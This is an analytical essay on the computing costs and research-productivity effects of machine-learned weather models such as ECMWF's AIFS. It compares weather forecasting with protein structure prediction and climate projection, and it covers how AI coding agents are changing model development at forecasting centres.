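The largest cost is the ERA5 reanalysis, which took $7.4 million of computing. That is 20,000 times what Keisler spent on training and about 250 times the cost of AIFS's final run. Keisler downloaded 2.1 terabytes of ERA5, roughly a thousandth of the full dataset. *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) used 43 years of its hourly data. Dueben and colleagues consider open, high-quality reanalyses an important reason why learned global models developed so fast. In a field without such a dataset, someone would have to build one first.

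ERA5 was not especially expensive by ECMWF's standards. Producing it took as much computing as 83,000 IFS forecasts. ECMWF now runs the 51 forecasts of its ensemble at 9 km, and two full ensembles a day would use that much computing in a little over two years. The $7.4 million covers only computing, not the staff who built ERA5, the decades of work on the IFS version that produced it, or the observations. A single generation of European weather satellites costs billions of euros. Governments paid for all of this to serve daily forecasting and climate research, years before anyone used it to train a competitive learned model.

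The computing for ERA5 was done once, but learned models continue to depend on reanalysis data. By the resolution rule, ERA6, with its 14 km grid, needs about eleven times as much computing as ERA5 for each year of weather.

Learned models also need a new analysis for every forecast, so ECMWF cannot switch off the IFS. 25% of ECMWF's supercomputer goes to time-critical work, 25% to member states and the rest to research (Treiber, 2024). The time-critical quarter includes the analysis as well as the forecasts, so replacing every daily IFS forecast with AIFS would directly free less than a quarter of the machine.

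The small teams also inherited ways to check their work. WeatherBench, which ECMWF helped to create in 2020, provided a common dataset and set of scores for learned models, and Keisler used it to compare his model with earlier ones. Its successor, *WeatherBench 2* (2023), includes results for the IFS, its ensemble average and Keisler's model, so new teams don't have to run them. In early 2023 ECMWF began running outside models every day from its own analysis and scoring them with its usual tools, which gave developers a free, independent test in real conditions. It also published the software.

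ECMWF benefited in turn. It based the first design of AIFS on Keisler's model and GraphCast, so it did not have to do that exploration itself. The centre has since released Anemoi, the software behind AIFS, and more than 12 of its member states use and contribute to it.

### Marginal and full cost

The cost of one learned forecast can be written as

cost = r + T/N + A + sE/N.

Here r is the cost of running the model once, T the cost of training it, N the number of forecasts it makes before the next version, A the cost of the analysis, E the cost of ERA5, and s the share of E charged to this model. The marginal cost of a forecast is r, because making one more adds to none of the other costs.

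The table uses the figures above and an assumed rate of four AIFS forecasts a day for a year, or 1,460 in all. ECMWF has not published the cost of an analysis in these units, so the table uses an assumed cost of $90, the same as an IFS forecast. The IFS needs the analysis too, so the table includes that cost for both systems.

| Costs included | IFS | AIFS Single | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $90 | $0.12 | AIFS 750 times cheaper |
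| + final training run | $90 | $21 | AIFS 4 times cheaper |
| + analysis | $180 | $111 | AIFS 1.6 times cheaper |
| + 1% of ERA5 | $180 | $161 | AIFS 1.1 times cheaper |
| + all of ERA5 instead | $180 | $5,180 | AIFS 29 times dearer |

The saving from a learned model depends heavily on how much compute the analysis is assumed to need. If both systems' totals include the analysis, the learned model can reduce total compute by a factor of at most 1 + F/A, where F is the compute for the IFS forecast and A is the compute for the analysis. If the analysis needs half as much compute as the forecast, the limit is a factor of three, however little the learned model uses. Only a system that forecasts well from observations alone, as GraphDOP is meant to do, could exceed that limit.

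Attributing all of ERA5 to one model for one year clearly overstates that model's share, since many learned models and thousands of other projects use the same data, but leaving ERA5 out understates what it would take to build such a model from scratch. The table also understates the computing behind the IFS, because it includes the training of AIFS but not the development of the IFS. ECMWF's research uses about twice as much of the supercomputer as its time-critical work does.

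Learned models have a larger cost advantage for ensembles. Running 51 IFS forecasts costs about $4,600, while running 51 AIFS forecasts costs $6. Even if an ensemble model cost ten times as much to train as AIFS Single, the learned ensemble would be about 20 times cheaper with training included. Including the cost of the analyses would shrink this advantage too, since the members start from slightly different ones.

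For a centre that already has an analysis and wants more forecasts, the right measure is the computing each extra forecast needs. Learned models need so little that Google could expand its cyclone ensemble from 50 to 1,000 members, and small weather services can now run a global model. For anyone hoping to replace physics-based forecasting altogether, the computing for the whole system matters. ECMWF runs AIFS alongside its physics-based system, so AIFS has so far added to the centre's computing.

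## What the case shows about AI and the productivity of research

A research programme can add to a centre's costs and still be productive, provided that each unit of effort brings more improvement than before. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as

research productivity = (yearly growth rate of A) / S.

A is whatever the research improves, such as crop yields. S is the amount of research, measured by the number of researchers or the number the research budget could hire. Dividing by S shows whether steady progress requires more and more research. The density of transistors on computer chips grew by about 35% a year for nearly half a century, but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by almost 7% a year. Bloom and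 colleagues found a decline of about 5% a year for crop seeds.

In weather forecasting, A is accuracy, and its growth can conveniently be measured in days of lead time. If errors grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, gaining one day requires an 18% cut in error, however good the forecast already is. One day per decade is therefore a steady proportional improvement of about 2% a year, and growth in chip density is also a proportional rate.

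Forecast skill improved by one day per decade while NOAA's computing power grew almost 60-fold per decade. The computing figure overstates the growth in research effort, because each calculation also became far cheaper. Measuring that growth would require forty years of budgets and staff numbers for both satellites and models. But if effort grew at all while forecasts improved at a constant rate, research productivity was already falling before machine-learned models arrived.

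### The argument that AI raised research productivity

AIFS allows a rough comparison of progress per person-year. ECMWF's machine learning project had about 15 posts, or some 30 person-years over its first two years. AIFS Single's lead of one-third of a day is therefore a gain of about 0.011 days per person-year. Physics-based forecasting gained 0.1 days a year, which would be the same rate only if nine people had produced all of its progress. The real number of people must be far higher, since Dueben and colleagues describe a large number of scientists and software developers still writing these models' code by hand.

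The 0.011 is a rough estimate. The 15 posts also covered hybrid models and forecasting from observations, which makes the figure too low, but ECMWF started from designs that Keisler and Google had already published, which makes it too high. Even if the true return were a fifth as large, physics-based forecasting would have matched it only if no more than 45 people had produced its gains.

The gain came more from a change of approach than from extra staff. ECMWF had used a neural network to imitate its calculation of thermal radiation as early as 1998. According to ECMWF, most work in the field between 2018 and 2022 still aimed to speed up or correct parts of physics-based models. In 2022, outsiders replaced the whole forecast run with a machine-learned model, and within a year a few small teams had caught up with a system that had taken decades to build.

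Other centres could then follow at little cost. ECMWF published the code and trained weights of AIFS Single, and 14 partners across Europe joined a pilot project built around the shared software, Anemoi. An early product was a global model with extra detail over the Nordic countries. ECMWF's free online course in machine learning for weather and climate drew more than 9,000 participants from 159 countries. ECMWF and Norway's weather service are also working with forecasters in Malawi on a package that fetches the analysis, runs a learned model and draws the maps, on a local machine if necessary.

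Copying increases the benefit from the original research, though it does not improve the best forecasts. A weather service that adopts AIFS gets most of the benefit without repeating the work. Adopting a physics-based model was much harder because running it took a supercomputer and specialists.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that AI improved only the forecast run, while observations and data assimilation still determine how fast forecasts improve. This is in line with the concern of Dueben and colleagues about reliance on physics-based systems.

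But Källén and Magnusson found that the forecast model had contributed more to thirty years of progress than better starting states or changes in the available observations. Gains from different stages also roughly add up in weather forecasting, because a better model immediately extends forecasts made from the same analysis. If the model supplied half of the old trend, or 0.05 days a year, and AI doubled that contribution, total progress would rise from 0.1 to 0.15 days a year, even if the other stages improved no faster than before.

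Many research projects are less forgiving, because their stages follow one another. If one stage takes a share p of the total time and AI makes it k times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/k)

times as fast. With p at one half, even an instantaneous first stage only doubles the speed. A chemist who can think of a thousand molecules in an hour still has to make and test them.

Learned methods are also entering the other stages of forecasting. ECMWF has developed a learned correction for model errors within 4D-Var, and ERA6 will use it. The centre expects machine learning will probably handle every stage one day, but says it still lags behind physics-based methods in data assimilation. The objection is therefore partly right for now. The problem it raises limits how fast forecasts can improve from here, but does not cancel the gain already made.

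A harder objection to answer is that the jump used up an opportunity. Governments had spent decades building the archive behind ERA5, and nobody had yet trained a competitive forecast model on it. The data remain available, but a second team that trains a similar model on them will not gain another third of a day. Each new year also adds only about 2% to the 44 years of data from 1979 to 2022.

Research productivity declined across the US economy even though inventors kept opening new lines of technology. After the 1930s, research effort rose 23-fold and productivity fell by a factor of 41. Bloom and colleagues consider the more hopeful possibility that each line runs into diminishing returns but new lines keep growth going, as when inventors moved from steam power to electric power and then to semiconductors. Learned forecasting would be one such new line.

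The best reply is that forecasters have other data to use. ECMWF holds more than an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of weather and climate data, and most of the observations it receives never reach the IFS. Better compression could make such archives easier to share. Dueben and colleagues cite a test that shrank European air-quality data by a factor of 17 and kept 99% of the real information, though the uncompressed data used more digits than necessary. They also note that simulations usually produce more data than instruments do, so a large archive may contain much less new information about the real atmosphere than its size suggests. Unused data can support further progress, but there is no reason to expect them to produce another jump of the same size.

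Producing a forecast with a thousandth of the energy makes forecasting more productive, but that is not the same as making research more productive. If AIFS had only matched the IFS while using less energy, A would not have changed.

Forecasts that need little computing can still help research by making experiments faster. AIFS takes two and a half minutes per forecast on one GPU, so a year of twice-daily forecasts takes about 30 hours. The same test with the IFS takes 15 days on 50 supercomputer nodes. Developers using AIFS can therefore try more ideas, or test each one on more weather. The correction that made AIFS's cyclone winds competitive took one scientist and a coding agent a few hours, and it would have been much harder to develop without a large stock of old forecasts to learn from. The saved computing should count towards research productivity only where it leads to better forecasts,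 as it did for cyclone winds.

### The conditions that favoured weather

In a January post on RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, the author questions how far AI's success in weather forecasting carries over to other fields. The author calls the results impressive, but describes being pressed to use AI for downscaling (adding regional detail to coarse climate projections) by people who do not seem to know that field's history. A long history does not rule out a jump, since weather forecasting also had a long history. But it also had four advantages that other fields may lack.

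Machine-learned weather models could train on ERA5, a long, uniform record of past weather, and forecasters score their predictions against observations every day. When Pangu-Weather and GraphCast appeared, many meteorologists suspected that smoothing the forecasts, or starting them from ERA5, had inflated the results. ECMWF's daily runs of the models soon showed that these effects explained only part of the gain.

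The target was also clear, because a developer can write "predict the atmosphere six hours from now" as a formula and train a model on it directly. Finally, the existing simulator provided a standard to beat and much of the training data, and it used so much computing power that replacing it could save a lot.

Protein structure prediction, which works out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, had similar advantages. Biologists have collected measured structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. Since 1994, a contest held every two years has asked teams to predict the position of each atom in structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The slow method was laboratory measurement rather than simulation, and a single structure could take months or years.

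Protein structure prediction also improved abruptly in the 2020 contest, where Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to laboratory accuracy for most of the proteins. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, an essay about research at the same company, Kohli (2026) describes protein folding as a grand challenge that AI has solved.

As in weather forecasting, the jump affected one stage of a longer process. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that drug discovery has not sped up nearly as much as mathematics. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction of what a protein does, a biologist must make the protein and test it in a living system.

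Climate projection lacks most of these advantages, although it studies the same atmosphere. According to an earlier RealClimate post, a weather forecast follows the atmosphere forward from a known starting state, whereas a climate projection mostly estimates how typical weather changes in response to outside conditions, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. The observed record covers only a narrow range of such conditions, and a projection for 2080 can't be checked against observations until about 2080.

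| Condition | Weather forecasting | Protein structure | Climate projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, uniform record | hourly since 1940 | measured structures since 1971 | few examples of different climates |
| Frequent tests against reality | every day | every two years | decades to wait |
| Clear target | the atmosphere six hours later | position of each atom | response to conditions not yet seen |
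| Expensive method to replace | physics-based forecast run | laboratory measurement | physics-based climate model |

*AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), another RealClimate post, describes the results so far from AIMIP, a project comparing learned atmosphere models trained on ERA5. The models did well at the short-range forecasts they were designed for. But when the experimenters raised ocean temperatures uniformly, the models' responses varied widely and were mostly unreliable.

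Gavin attributes this to the models learning correlations rather than physics. Weather tends to persist, so a model trained on ERA5 learns that the next few hours will look much like the last few. If the ocean suddenly warms, the model still predicts little change in air temperature when it should predict warming. Training on physics-based simulations with abrupt, almost random changes in ocean temperature might teach models to separate cause from correlation, but modellers would have to run their simulations very differently.

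This does not contradict the finding by Rackow and colleagues that learned models made skilful ten-day forecasts for a simulated 2049. Those forecasts started from an atmosphere that had already warmed, so the models did not have to predict the warming. Weather with no counterpart in the training data is harder to forecast. ECMWF describes an experiment at the University of Chicago in which researchers removed the strongest tropical cyclones from ERA5 before training a model. The trained model could not produce cyclones of that strength.

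Climate projection has a simulator that takes a lot of computing to run, so that condition is not enough by itself. Learned imitations of climate models already help tune those models, fill in extra emissions scenarios and enlarge ensembles. Scientists can trust the imitations for this work because they can check the results against the original model. But an imitation that learns only from a simulator will generally inherit the simulator's errors. AIFS could beat the IFS because it learned from ERA5, which contains decades of corrections from real observations, and daily scores against new observations showed that it did.

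The two comparisons suggest that the record and the tests matter more than how slow the old method was. A field with both is a better candidate for a similar jump than one that only has slow simulations. But two comparisons cannot establish which of the conditions are essential, especially since anyone listing them already knows that weather forecasting succeeded.

### How work is changing in forecasting centres

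Climate modellers cannot quickly test a projection against reality, but they can test a translation of their software by checking whether it reproduces the original's results. Most climate models are written in Fortran, a programming language from the 1950s, and run on ordinary processors rather than GPUs. According to Gavin, some groups spent years and millions of dollars rewriting their models for GPUs, and most others could not afford to. AI coding agents, which write and run programs and correct them after each test, are making such rewrites more affordable.

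*An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a complete translation of FESOM2, an ocean and sea-ice model used in climate research. Experts directed Anthropic's Claude Code, which first translated the Fortran into C, a simpler target, and then into a version of C++ that runs on both ordinary processors and GPUs. The new model stayed faithful to the original in simulations of several years and ran fast enough for practical use.

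In August 2026, Koldunov and colleagues reported that agents had quickly translated a full ocean model into JAX, a programming system designed for machine learning. Gavin points out that the JAX version also gained automatic differentiation, which calculates how a small change in any input would alter the result. Both 4D-Var and neural network training need this calculation, and writing the code for it by hand is slow for a large model. *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX* (2026) applies a similar method to atmospheric code. Its agents compare each translation with the Fortran original, fix errors, and then look for steps that waste time on the GPU.

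Dueben and colleagues expect this way of working to spread through forecasting centres. Specialists now jointly maintain large programs and improve them in small steps, and a change typically takes about a year to get from research into daily forecasting. With agents, development and testing could become many times faster. Scientists and engineers would write less code and spend more time designing tests, managing agents and monitoring results. Smaller teams could each look after one component, and smaller countries could run and adapt models that they currently cannot manage.

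To prepare, centres would need to divide their programs into parts with clear connections between them, so that an agent can change and test one part without handling the whole. They would also need automatic tests good enough to catch the agent's mistakes. Dueben and colleagues present this as one plausible scenario, and most of it has yet to happen.

ECMWF has started more modestly in using AI for work on the IFS. ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) describes an assistant that answers staff questions about the system's code and documents. It searches for exact terms and for passages with a similar meaning, and a language model writes the answer from what it finds. ECMWF runs it on a cloud service shared with EUMETSAT because some of the code is not public. Early experience suggests that it helps people find the right code faster and learn unfamiliar parts of the IFS, but ECMWF is still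 testing it with a limited group.

Other changes have been slower than expected. Gavin reports that physics-based models with learned components for small-scale processes remain mostly experimental. Connecting Fortran programs to Python ones is awkward, and the learned components fail or give nonsensical results more often than the formulas they replace.

Faster development also brings risks. Dueben and colleagues warn that as developers rely more on automatic scores, models may pass every test but do badly on anything the tests leave out. Staff could also lose the knowledge they need to explain why a forecast failed. The article suggests keeping scientists involved in daily forecasting and diagnosis, and testing how systems break down. These precautions matter more in forecasting than in most research because a weather service has to issue warnings at any hour, even when its newest software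 fails.

### When testing becomes the bottleneck

The expected shift from writing code to checking it matches what scientists in other fields report. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain with data on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research.

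About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. The backlog of untested ideas had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%. According to Hall, 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, so someone in that group who saved seven hours would keep a little over five at most.

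These are scientists' own estimates, and they do not measure discoveries. Hall notes that the survey recruited people through online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users. Google, which sells AI tools, led the study. But it has little reason to exaggerate the bottlenecks, so the findings about them are more persuasive than the estimates of hours saved.

Studies by other teams suggest the same. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to ask for a correction or a check. Liao and colleagues, who work for or with OpenAI, caution that speeding up some tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks remain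 slow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the most urgent question for science funders.

Weather forecasting avoids much of this bottleneck, because most of its tests need no laboratory. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that computational fields can go from idea to test entirely on a computer, although they still need computing power, good data and good benchmarks. A forecaster with a new model can run it on last year's weather and have scores within days. In the physical sciences and engineering, by contrast, about a third of the scientists surveyed said experiments or data collection were their main constraint.

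This makes forecasting a favourable case even among the sciences that use AI heavily, so its gain is a poor guide to what a biology laboratory should expect. Coding agents might speed up forecasting research more than most other research, partly because they can propose a change, run the model and read the score without waiting for anyone to carry out an experiment.

Some tests in forecasting still take time, however fast the software becomes. A new satellite must collect data before anyone can learn how much it helps, and researchers can't compare rare large errors fairly until enough winters have passed.
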